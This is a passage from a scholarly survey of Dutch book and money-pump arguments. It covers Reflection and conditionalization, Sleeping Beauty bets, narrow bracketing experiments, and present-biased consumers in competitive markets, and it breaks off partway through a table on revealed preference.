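Briggs tries to distinguish incoherence from self-doubt formally. Someone who believes both a statement and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. But if a person only believes that she holds two such beliefs, she is doubting herself, and she could be right, because it is possible to hold contradictory beliefs.

To apply this to bets, Briggs holds fixed the bets that the agent's actual credences support and asks how they would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where her credences are different. Bets that lose in all of these situations reveal incoherence, while bets that lose only in the situations where her credences would support them reveal self-doubt.

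Suppose Monday's bets are the version that mentions the supporter's future credence, and on Thursday that credence isn't 0.4, so she has lost 10 cents and makes no further bet. If her credence had been 0.4 and the team had gone on to win the final, the two bets she actually made would have gained her 50 cents. She would also have sold one of them back, but the test considers only the bets that her actual credences support, so this book reveals self-doubt.

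In the original version, Monday's bets are only about football. Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that the supporter can't be mistaken about her evidence, and so considers only situations that agree with what she has learned. If she has learned that the team won the semi-final, she has made all three bets, and if she has learned that it lost, she has made two. Either way, she loses in every situation Briggs considers. This Dutch book shows incoherence, so we can keep conditionalization and give up Reflection.

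The timing of the bets makes no difference to the test. Briggs describes an agent who merely suspects that her present credences aren't additive. A bookmaker can make a book against her with bets placed all at once, some of which he calls off if her suspicion is false, but this book also reveals only self-doubt.

The test gives the verdicts most people want, but without the restriction about evidence, the original book would fail as well. After a defeat on Wednesday, the supporter has only Monday's two bets, and these would have gained her 50 cents if the team had won both matches. Briggs excludes that situation because it conflicts with what the supporter has learned. But on Thursday the supporter also knows her own credence, and the test doesn't hold that fixed.

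Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test demands too much for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, she proposes a different test, modelled on logical inconsistency. An agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses however we interpret the statements in them. The books for the laws of probability pass this test, but the book for Reflection fails it, presumably because "my credence will be 0.4" could then mean anything, so nothing would connect it to the price she accepts on Thursday. Mahtani leaves open whether the book for conditionalization passes. Pust replies in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that her test fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and doesn't undermine the book for Reflection after all. There is still no agreed test, and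 each proposal so far has started from the verdicts it was meant to deliver.

Briggs's replacement for Reflection is easier to accept. You should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence, and otherwise correct for the error you expect. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed right, and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrong. Your current credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, should therefore be 0.95, which is your future credence of 1 minus an expected error of 0.05.

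The supporter can do the same calculation. Her future credence of 0.4 will be too low by 0.2, so her credence now, supposing she will have that future credence, should be 0.6, and it is. If the drop to 0.4 came from a mood she expected and couldn't prevent, she would have nothing to correct on Monday, and the bookmaker would still make his 10 cents.

### Beauty's bets

In all these cases the agent can remember on Thursday what she bought on Monday. The Sleeping Beauty problem removes this link. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. Adam Elga argued that her credence in heads should then be 1/3, while Lewis argued for 1/2.

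Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book against the second answer in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds. Each time she wakes, she bets $10 on heads at even odds, which is fair if her credence in heads is 1/2.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A bookmaker who knew what day it was would know more than Beauty, because a waking on Tuesday means that the coin landed tails. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty. The bookmaker doesn't need to remember anything, since he offers the same bet at every waking.

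If Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1/3, she will bet on heads only if she stands to win $20 for every $10 she risks. She then ends up $5 ahead after heads and $5 behind after tails. Her gains and losses always balance in this way, so no combination of such bets guarantees a loss.

The book against 1/2 works only because Beauty pays twice after tails. If Tuesday's bet were cancelled, she would gain $5 after tails instead of losing $5. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb objected in 2006 that betting odds are a poor guide to credences in a case like this. Even someone who believed the coin was fair would refuse to bet $10 on heads at even odds if the bookmaker were going to double her loss after tails.

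Whether Beauty can reason this way depends on how she thinks about the other waking. She can't remember it, and nothing she does now affects it. If she considers only what her present choice will cause, as causal decision theory requires, a credence of 1/2 makes the $10 bet fair. But she will be in the same state of mind at both wakings, so accepting the bet now is very good evidence that she also accepts it on the other day. Evidential decision theory requires her to count that evidence, because it ranks choices by what she can expect on learning that she has made them. With a credence of 1/2, she then sees equal chances of winning $10 and losing $20, so she refuses.

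In 2010 Briggs showed that causal and evidential decision theory favour different answers. A bookmaker can guarantee that Beauty loses money if she follows causal decision theory with a credence of 1/2 in heads, or evidential decision theory with a credence of 1/3. The evidential Beauty with a credence of 1/3 counts the result after tails twice and also thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. She therefore considers a bet fair if, at each waking, it wins her $5 after tails and loses her $20 after heads. If on Sunday the bookmaker also sells her an even $15 bet on heads, she loses $5 overall whichever way the coin lands.

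So the bets alone don't settle what Beauty should believe. Her gains and losses carry over from one waking to the other, but her reasons for accepting or refusing a bet carry over only if she treats her own choice as evidence about a choice she can't remember. Kai Draper and Joel Pust avoided this difficulty in 2008 by having someone tell Beauty on Monday that it is Monday. She then bets only once after Sunday, so the two decision theories agree. On Lewis's view, her credence in heads should now rise to 2/3, and she will risk $20 to win $10 on heads. Together with Sunday's bet on tails, this loses her $5 whichever way the coin lands. Someone whose credence starts at 1/2 and stays there on hearing that it is Monday avoids this Dutch book.

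### Updating without a bookmaker

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended conditionalization with an argument that does not involve bets. They showed that an agent should expect conditionalization to make her credences more accurate than any other plan for revising them would. This holds for the Brier score and for any other measure on which coherent agents expect their own credences to be the most accurate.

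On Monday, the supporter thinks that if the team wins on Wednesday, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the final. Given a win on Wednesday, the expected inaccuracy of a credence of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. For a credence of 0.4, it is 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4², or 0.28. So by the credences she has when she makes her gloomy plan, it has a higher expected inaccuracy than conditionalizing.

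By Thursday her credence may have dropped to 0.4, in which case she will expect 0.4 to be more accurate than 0.6, by the same arithmetic. Greaves and Wallace show which plan she should make on Monday, but not that she should carry it out. Someone who shares Hedden's view can accept their whole argument and still deny that Monday's plan has any authority on Thursday.

In 2020, Briggs and Richard Pettigrew published an argument that doesn't favour the earlier point of view. They add together the inaccuracy of the agent's credences before and after learning. Some other combination of credences and plan is certain to have a lower total if her plan is not to conditionalize, but none is if she plans to conditionalize. The table compares the supporter's totals with those of someone who also has credence 0.5 in winning the semi-final, but has credence 0.47 in winning the final given a win on Wednesday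 and plans to keep it. Each total is the sum of the Brier scores for the person's credences in the three possible outcomes, as held on Monday and on Thursday.

| | From 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.47 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Wins both matches | 1.500 | 1.467 |
| Wins the semi-final, loses the final | 1.300 | 1.287 |
| Loses the semi-final | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The alternative has the lower total inaccuracy in every row, but its inaccuracy is not lower on every day. If the team wins both matches, the alternative's inaccuracy is 0.905 on Monday, against 0.780 for the supporter's own credences, and 0.562 on Thursday, against 0.720. To prefer the alternative for its lower total, she has to accept less accurate beliefs on one day in exchange for more accurate ones on another.

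The argument involves no money, but it still depends on adding the scores from both days into one total. We could also add a wife's score on Monday to her husband's on Thursday. If her credence was 0.6 and his would be 0.4, the same table would show that the two of them could be certain of a better total. That would not give either of them a reason to change their mind unless they already cared about their accuracy as a couple.

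## A shared budget in place of an exploiter

The dean and the bookmaker choose their offers so that the victim's losses add up. Losses can also add up without an exploiter if the results of separate choices all go into one account.

### Two decisions on one questionnaire

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to make two decisions about imaginary sums of money. The students had to read both before answering either.

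| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Second | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most students avoided the risk when they stood to gain and took it when they stood to lose. The most popular combination was A and D, which 73 per cent chose, and the least popular was B and C, with 3 per cent. The next table adds up the results.

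| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 − 0 = +$240 | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = +$250 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each column. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 people to choose between the two totals, all of them chose B and C.

If one draw settles both gambles, so that B wins exactly when D costs nothing, a student who chooses A and D is $10 worse off whatever happens. If the draws are separate, she might be glad of her choice, because she could be lucky with D when she would have been unlucky with B. The objection to her choice is then that it gave her the same chances of worse results. Economists say that B and C "stochastically dominate" A and D. Gustafsson relies on a principle of this kind in his argument against the Allais preferences.

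This loss requires very few of the links between trades that a money pump uses. The student never hands over anything she received earlier, the decisions have no order, and nobody reacts to her answers. The two results only have to be added into one total that she cares about.

Like the bettors Schick defended, the students could have turned down the package, since they could see all of it, but most apparently never considered its parts together.

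### Why most attitudes to risk can fail

A narrow bracketer makes each decision as if it were the only one, while a broad bracketer chooses between the possible totals. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that narrow bracketing can lead nearly anyone to make dominated choices, not only people who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount a person likes as much as the gamble. Suppose that adding the same sum to every prize in some gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium. Then there are two independent choices, each between a gamble and a sure payment, in which she will pick a dominated combination.

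For example, a man values a coin toss that pays $0 or $100 at $40, and one that pays $1,000 or $1,100 at $1,048. He dislikes risk in both cases, but his risk premium is $10 for the first gamble and $2 for the second.

| Choice | Sure payment | Coin toss | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $41 | $0 or $100 | Sure payment |
| Second | $1,047 | $1,000 or $1,100 | Coin toss |

He ends up with an even chance of $1,041 or $1,141. If he had made the opposite choices, he would have had an even chance of $1,047 or $1,147. He paid to avoid a risk in one choice when he could have avoided the same risk more cheaply in the other. With sure payments closer to his own valuations, the loss could be almost $8, the difference between his two risk premiums.

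The exception is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose risk premium for a gamble stays the same when we add any fixed sum to every prize. If she maximises expected utility, her utility is an exponential function of money, such as −e^(−rx), or in the limiting case a linear one. Independent gambles elsewhere never affect her best choice, so she can safely ignore them. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree that this family of functions is not the best fit for people.

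Even this exception disappears if the gambles can be correlated. Suppose a woman always prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. She can choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Bracketing narrowly, she takes $40 twice and gets $80, although the two tickets together would have paid $100 however the coin landed. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's restatement of de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem, any narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral can end up with a dominated combination when gambles are correlated. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, describe a related problem in which investors may ignore the risks they already bear and so miss chances to offset them.

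Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that if someone makes enough varied decisions, a single bad pair among them makes the whole combination dominated. An exploiter would look for the bad pair, but a person who pays for everything from one bank account may come across it unaided. Rabin and Weizsäcker don't show how often people meet such pairs of choices in ordinary life.

### How many people bracket narrowly

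Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment at University College London, using pounds instead of dollars and amounts a hundredth of the size. Of 53 people who played for real money, 28 per cent chose A and D. The figure was 34 per cent when the small sums were imaginary and 54 per cent when the imaginary sums were as large as in the original. Another 45 people, also playing for small real sums, chose from the four combinations with the totals already worked out, and none chose A and D.

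In a survey of American households that used large hypothetical sums, 66 per cent of respondents chose A and D when they saw two decisions, but only 6 per cent did when they saw the combined totals. In another problem, though, 29 per cent chose the dominated combination even when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this result, and narrow bracketing can't explain it because these respondents saw the totals.

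Assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, they estimate from the survey that people made about 89 per cent of their decisions narrowly. Without that assumption, they compared two groups who faced the same possible totals divided up in different ways, and found that broad bracketers could account for at most a third of the choices. They also calculate that a typical respondent could lose about $183 in one pair of choices, with no gain above $2,500 and no loss above $1,550. Someone would have to choose the pair carefully to make the loss that large, so the figure better measures what an exploiter could take than what a shared budget costs people by accident.

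Later experiments tested narrow bracketing without relying on attitudes to risk. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports one in which people shopped for goods in two places at different prices, and their pay depended on their combined purchases. Suppose a shopper has a $6 voucher for each of two shops and wants equal numbers of apples and oranges. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. A narrow bracketer buys two of each in both shops and goes home with four of each. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, and goes home with six of each.

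In the actual experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions. Ellis and Freeman also ran experiments on investing and on dividing money between two strangers. Across all three experiments, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of participants.

The experiment with strangers shows why broad bracketing can look unfair to someone who sees only one part of a decision. When people had $16 to divide between two strangers in one part, narrow bracketers gave them $7.75 and $8.25 on average. Broad bracketers gave one stranger $14 and the other $2, then gave the second stranger all $12 in the other part, so that each received $14.

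Ellis and Freeman also encouraged people to examine both parts before choosing. More people then looked at both, but only a few more bracketed broadly. In one online version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to work out the totals.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, found the same neglect in choices about work. They hired online workers to decode sequences of letters. Some chose between decoding 15 sequences for $6 and 30 sequences for a higher total, and on average they wanted at least $2.88 for the extra work. Others learned that they had to decode 15 sequences for $2 anyway, and chose between no extra sequences for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for a larger sum. The possible totals were identical, but this group wanted only $2.07 on average. Workers only had to add 15 sequences and $2 to each option to see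 the totals, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that the neglect was a mistake and not a sensible way to save mental effort.

*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, a later version of the paper, proves that narrow and broad bracketing can be told apart only if a person would pay more for some bundle of goods in one choice than in another. Someone can then get her to buy the bundle at the high price and sell it at the low price in simultaneous choices.

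### The hospital's money

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) includes an example without gambles or shops. Robert runs a hospital with a $100 million budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people.

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he acts as if a life were worth at least $1 million in one programme and no more than about $33,000 in the other. By doing the opposite, he could save two more people and have $900,000 of the $1 million left. Yudkowsky argues that unless Robert's choices fit a single price per life, he could save more lives by moving the same money around. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as when a good option costs more than Robert has left.

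Robert's spending is a mistake only if he can move the money. Suppose a donor gave the $1 million for transplants and will take back whatever the hospital doesn't spend on them. Suppose also that the dialysis unit has used up its own budget. Robert's spending still implies two very different prices for a life, but cancelling the transplant would save nobody.

Because Robert cares about the total, he has a reason to get the two budgets joined. If the donor let him move the money but kept 90 cents of every dollar, he should agree, since the remaining $100,000 would buy the dialysis machine. But until someone joins the budgets, he has no reason to spend as if a life had the same price in both programmes.

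### Taking the accounts apart

The shopper's vouchers can't move between shops either, but she still loses by bracketing narrowly, because all her fruit ends up in the same bowl, where an apple from one shop is as good as one from the other.

In both examples, the choices involve the same two things, which can be traded for each other. The shops both supply apples and oranges, and the hospital's programmes both use money and save lives. Even Tversky and Kahneman's gambles fit if one draw determines the outcome of both, because the student is then trading money she will have if she is lucky for money she will have if she isn't.

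This kind of waste can't occur when two choices have only one thing in common. Fallucchi and Kaufmann consider someone who makes one choice about work and money and another about food and money. She can get more money only by working more or eating less, so if each choice is sensible by itself, no other combination gives her more money for the same work and food. She may still do badly by considering the choices separately, because an expensive week of meals could make overtime more attractive. They show that she can safely consider them separately if every dollar is worth the same to her and neither the work nor the food affects how she feels about the other.

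Suppose the shopper eats the fruit from the first shop at work and the fruit from the second at home, and wants equal numbers of apples and oranges in each place. Buying two of each at both shops gives her exactly that. She gives up two apples for an orange at work and only half an apple for one at home, but she loses nothing by it. Buying six apples for work and six oranges for home would give her more fruit altogether, but no oranges at work and no apples at home. She treats the fruit at work and the fruit at home as separate, as the accountant does the office trip and the family holiday.

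### An agent who doesn't count the total

All these results assume an agent who cares about totals. Ellis and Freeman arrange this by paying people for the sum of what they choose, and Yudkowsky stipulates it for Robert. One could reply that such an agent has already linked its own choices, so unsurprisingly it can lose without an exploiter.

The reply is right that these agents want a larger total, but wanting it doesn't make them calculate it. The unanimous choice between the totals suggests that the students who chose A and D wanted more money. Their payoffs and aims were linked, but they made the decisions separately. We can therefore call their choice a mistake by their own standards without asking what they would do if they met an exploiter.

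We can't say this of an agent that doesn't care about the total. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveller who paid to go to Paris and then paid to come home. The traveller isn't worried, because he wanted some time in Paris. The group's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* suggests that an agent might care about whole histories instead of adding up separate successes.

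We can test whether an agent cares about the total by showing it the totals, as Tversky and Kahneman did. If it then changes its choices, it cared about the total but hadn't added it up. If it doesn't, we may have been counting something it doesn't want. The test isn't conclusive. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's puzzling case, 29 per cent of people chose the worse total even when they could see both, and it is hard to believe that they all wanted less money.

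An agent that doesn't care about the total may also work for someone who does. Suppose Robert leaves the spending to the heads of the transplant and dialysis units, and each cares only about his own patients. The head of transplants is consistent when he refuses to give up $1 million, even though his colleague could save three people with a tenth of it. The hospital's board cares about all the patients, so it has a reason to overrule him, but it can do so only if it sees both units' figures and has the authority to move the money.

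## Competing traders and experiments with arbitrage

The hospital's board can move money between two units because it controls both. Nobody controls a market in that way, but economists have often assumed that some of the many people looking for profitable trades would exploit anyone with inconsistent preferences. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two conclusions they draw from this assumption. One is that people who can be money-pumped will go bankrupt, so they won't matter much to the economy. The other is that the preferences that allow money-pumping must be rare, because we rarely see anyone being pumped. Neither conclusion follows if traders don't exploit such people.

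### Three days of food

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, study consumers whose preferences change over time. In Laibson's example, told here with food, a man has 3 units for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday. The utility of *c* units on any day is ln *c*, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. He is present-biased, which here means that he gives every later day half the weight of the current one:

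- On Monday he maximises ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃).
- On Tuesday he maximises ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃.

On Monday he therefore gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, but on Tuesday he gives Tuesday twice the weight of Wednesday. He is also naive, because he doesn't expect this change.

Suppose he can trade with only one person. On Monday the trader offers him a plan with less food in total but equal amounts on Tuesday and Wednesday. He accepts because the new plan is as good as the old one by his Monday preferences. On Tuesday the trader returns and gives him more food for that day in exchange for a larger amount of Wednesday's. If several traders compete for his business, each can win it by offering slightly more food than the others, until they exchange food between days one for one.

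| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after Monday's trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after Tuesday's trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders, after Monday's trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, after Tuesday's trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The single trader leaves the person with less food on every day. With competing traders, he changes his mind just as often but ends up with the food he started with.

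Laibson compares this to someone who thinks an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for it. The mistake costs him nothing, because shops charge him the same price for apples as everyone else. But if he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the mistake could be very expensive.

At fixed market prices, whatever the man receives in a trade is worth as much as what he gives up. He could end up with less food on every day only if his holdings were worth less at those prices, and no such trade can reduce their value.

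Laibson and Yariv prove that this protection extends to any number of consumers, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out two of the assumptions. Consumers must know current and future prices, which must not change from one day to the next. Their preferences must also be time-separable, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each day's consumption.

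Laibson and Yariv give a counterexample to show that the theorem can fail when preferences are not separable. On the first day, a woman cares only about what she will consume on the third. On the second day, her preferences will change so that the richer she is, the less she buys for the third day. If she foresees this, she does best to get rid of some of her wealth on the first day, even though nobody is cheating her. This cannot happen with the kind of separable preferences the theorem assumes, because a richer person with those preferences buys more for both remaining days.

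The theorem undermines both of the economists' conclusions. The man with the food doesn't go bankrupt, and the fact that nobody pumps him is no evidence that his preferences are consistent. His purchases may not reveal the inconsistency either. Selden and Wei show that present-biased consumers with logarithmic utility buy exactly what someone with unchanging preferences would buy. By their formula, he behaves in the market like someone who always maximises ln *c*₁ + ⅔ ln *c*₂ + ⅓ ln *c*₃, and only a trader who can set his own terms would notice the difference.

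### No sure loss, but every self worse off

Even when traders compete, trading can leave him worse off. Suppose he starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. He again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so this isn't a Dutch book, but by his preferences on each of the three days he would have done better not to trade.

| Utility by his preferences on | If he keeps 2.5, 2, 1.5 | If he ends with 3, 2, 1 |
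|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Tuesday | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Wednesday | 0.41 | 0 |

Foresight doesn't protect him. If he refuses to trade on Monday, he will still move some of Wednesday's food to Tuesday when Tuesday comes. By his Monday preferences, that would give him a utility of only 1.42, so he eats more on Monday and gets 1.45.

He could avoid this by buying a plan on Monday that he can't change, much as the accountant pays for a stamp on her voucher. Laibson points out that this works only if the man knows his preferences will change and no third party offers him a way out of the contract. The contract must also allow for unexpected events, because an irreversible plan is risky for someone who may have made a mistake.

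Economists disagree about how much long contracts help. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as the contract gets longer, because consumption is smooth in every period but the last. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, are less optimistic about borrowers who underestimate their present bias. In their model, competing lenders offer a loan with an early repayment schedule that the borrower expects to follow and a later, more expensive one that she will choose instead. The lenders make no profit overall, but she borrows too much because she thinks the loan is cheaper than it is. This happens even if she underestimates her bias only slightly.

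### Where the loss goes

Laibson and Yariv's theorem seems to conflict with Gustafsson's reply that victims would still lose their money if exploiters competed.

He is right if the exploiters merely share the work. If three deans each make one of the swaps and charge as much as the professor will pay, they divide the profit and the professor loses as much as before. But if all three offer him the same swap, he can take the cheapest offer, so the price falls and he loses less. Laibson and Yariv's traders compete in this way.

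Some pumps also need the exploiter to control which offers the agent receives, and competition removes that control. In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor has no reason to pay the dean $20 if rival deans can still offer him contracts B and C.

Even when traders compete, the accountant still bears the cost of trading. Suppose they charge her 10 cents to exchange a voucher, which is what it costs them to print a new one. If she swaps twice a day, she loses 20 cents a day and no trader makes a profit. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) gives an earlier version of the theorem that allows for such costs. It finds that Dutch books are then plausible only when people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The accountant has such beliefs if she pays each morning without realizing that she will want to swap back in the evening.

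Customers can also lose money to one another. Laibson describes banks that charge fees some customers don't foresee. Suppose an account costs $60 a year to provide and carries $100 in hidden fees. Half the customers overlook the fees, and the rest avoid them with effort worth $5. Competing banks will charge $10 for an account, because the fees bring in an average of $50 per customer. The banks break even, but each unwary customer pays $110, which is $50 more than the account costs to provide, and that $50 subsidizes a careful customer who pays only $10. An honest bank that charged $60 and explained its rivals' fees would attract nobody, since any customer who understood the explanation would prefer to pay a rival $10 and avoid the fees.

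If every customer overlooked the fees, competing banks would pay people $40 to open an account. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this would attract people who only want the $40. If there are enough of them, banks will keep their prices higher and make a profit despite the competition. Customers lose money here because the bank knows about fees they have missed, so this isn't a money pump.

The theorem describes what happens in a certain kind of market, so it doesn't conflict with Gustafsson's argument, which only requires that an exploiter without competitors be possible. The theorem also doesn't cover the professor, because it assumes that each consumer has an orderly ranking at any one time, and his ranking is circular.

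### Pumping people in the laboratory

Experimenters can supply the exploiter themselves, and several have done so to study preference reversals. A typical experiment uses pairs of bets like these:

- The P bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The $ bet has 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50, and otherwise wins $16.

In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose the P bet but set a higher price on the $ bet. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) reviews the research that followed. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result but confirmed it. When people played for real money, they set a higher price on the $ bet in 70 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the P bet.

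When someone prices the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3 but prefers the P bet, the cause usually seems to be faulty pricing rather than circular preferences. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman examined one common kind of reversal by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money. Only 10 per cent of these reversals came from circular choices. In about two thirds, people had priced the $ bet above a sum that they chose over the bet. Their preferences differ between choosing and pricing, as the accountant's differ between work and home, so an exploiter has to trade with them in both ways.

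In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien did this. Each person chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve, and then repeated the whole procedure. In some groups, the experimenters warned people that they might have to make any trade that matched their answers, but didn't mention a money pump. After each run, they pumped everyone once for each reversal. With the prices above, they would sell someone the $ bet for $5, exchange it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3, which cost the person $2.

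| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, without arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, with arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, without arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, with arbitrage | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after being pumped. Reversals fell much more in the groups with arbitrage, but those groups started with more of them, and in the second run the two kinds of group were almost level. The difference is clearer in the price gap, the amount each reversal costs, which fell by 46 per cent with arbitrage and 29 per cent without. After losing money, people still reversed their preferences in about a quarter of the pairs.

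Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher design in 1990. Their 83 participants saw one pair of bets at a time and knew they would have to make any trade that matched their answers. The experimenters pumped anyone who reversed, then repeated the pair until the answers were consistent. People who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds. The table shows how many people reversed when they first saw each pair.

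| | People already pumped | People not yet pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | none yet | 29 of 83 |
| Second pair | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third pair | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, losing money had made people more consistent than those who had never made a costly mistake, but it may not have taught them much about their preferences. Nobody ever played the bets, so participants' preferences between them were irrelevant, as Braga points out. Participants could protect their money by giving any consistent set of answers.

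### Discipline without a trader

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether this discipline carries over to choices that nobody can exploit. People faced market-like discipline in one setting and valued lotteries in another, where no one traded against them. The discipline carried over, even when the choices in the second setting were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

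This is the best evidence in these experiments that an exploiter can affect choices he has no part in. But in both settings people compared lotteries and put values on them, so a rule learned in one was easy to apply in the other. A rule learned from pricing bets would be much harder to apply to choosing a career.

People stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. This makes sense if they had been overpricing the $ bet, but they may just have learned to give low prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a follow-up, *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren 2007), in which pumping also reduced the values people gave to other long shots that they priced on their own, not as part of a comparison between two bets. People may therefore have become more cautious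 about long shots in general without becoming more consistent.

The follow-up also included people who never lost any money. The experimenters only explained money pumps to them with made-up examples, and this had similar effects. So people may only need to see how their choices and prices fit together, which they can learn from an explanation as well as from a loss.

Experiments with ordinary auctions, which involve no money pump, have given mixed results. In one published by James Cox and David Grether in 1996, groups of five people offered to sell the same bet five times in a row, and the lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price. Among people who chose the P bet, the share who priced the $ bet higher fell from 75 to 28 per cent. But the opposite reversal rose from 8 to 33 per cent among those who chose the $ bet, so the remaining pattern looked more like random error than consistency.

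Loomes and colleagues suspect that such auctions can hide reversals. Bidders who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their bids towards the last market price, which is low in this kind of auction. That would reduce their prices for the $ bet most, because their prices for that bet vary most. Loomes and colleagues therefore ran auctions in which the middle bid set the price. Their 175 participants bid six times for each bet, as buyers and as sellers, and then chose between a P bet and a $ bet.

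| | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, first round | 49 | 10 |
| Selling prices, sixth round | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices, first round | 39 | 10 |
| Buying prices, sixth round | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly for both kinds of price. The gap between buying and selling prices for the same bet shrank with experience, so the participants learned something. But in an auction for one bet, a bidder suffers only from buying or selling that bet at a price she regrets. No one compares her prices for two bets with her choice between them, as an arbitrageur would.

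Other evidence is more favourable to markets. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people's choices and prices are more consistent when they have a financial incentive to answer truthfully, and that stable preferences with some random error can explain the results. *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (List and Millimet 2005) used data from more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 and arranged market experience for them, to avoid comparing eager traders with everyone else. Their earlier paper, *The Market* (2004), reports considerable evidence that markets make individuals more rational. Both sets of results could arise without a money pump, since people can also learn from practice or from thinking harder when money is at stake.

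Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday life from the arbitrage experiments. They write that outside the laboratory, people usually meet open money pumping only in confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent. Lewis's advice about sneaky Dutchmen is much the same.

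### How much money is in a shopping basket

Economists can calculate from a shopper's purchases how much an arbitrageur could have made, without actually money-pumping anyone. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple example, which we can retell using tins of beans and soup.

| | Price of beans | Price of soup | What he buys | What he pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
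|---|---|---|---|---|---|
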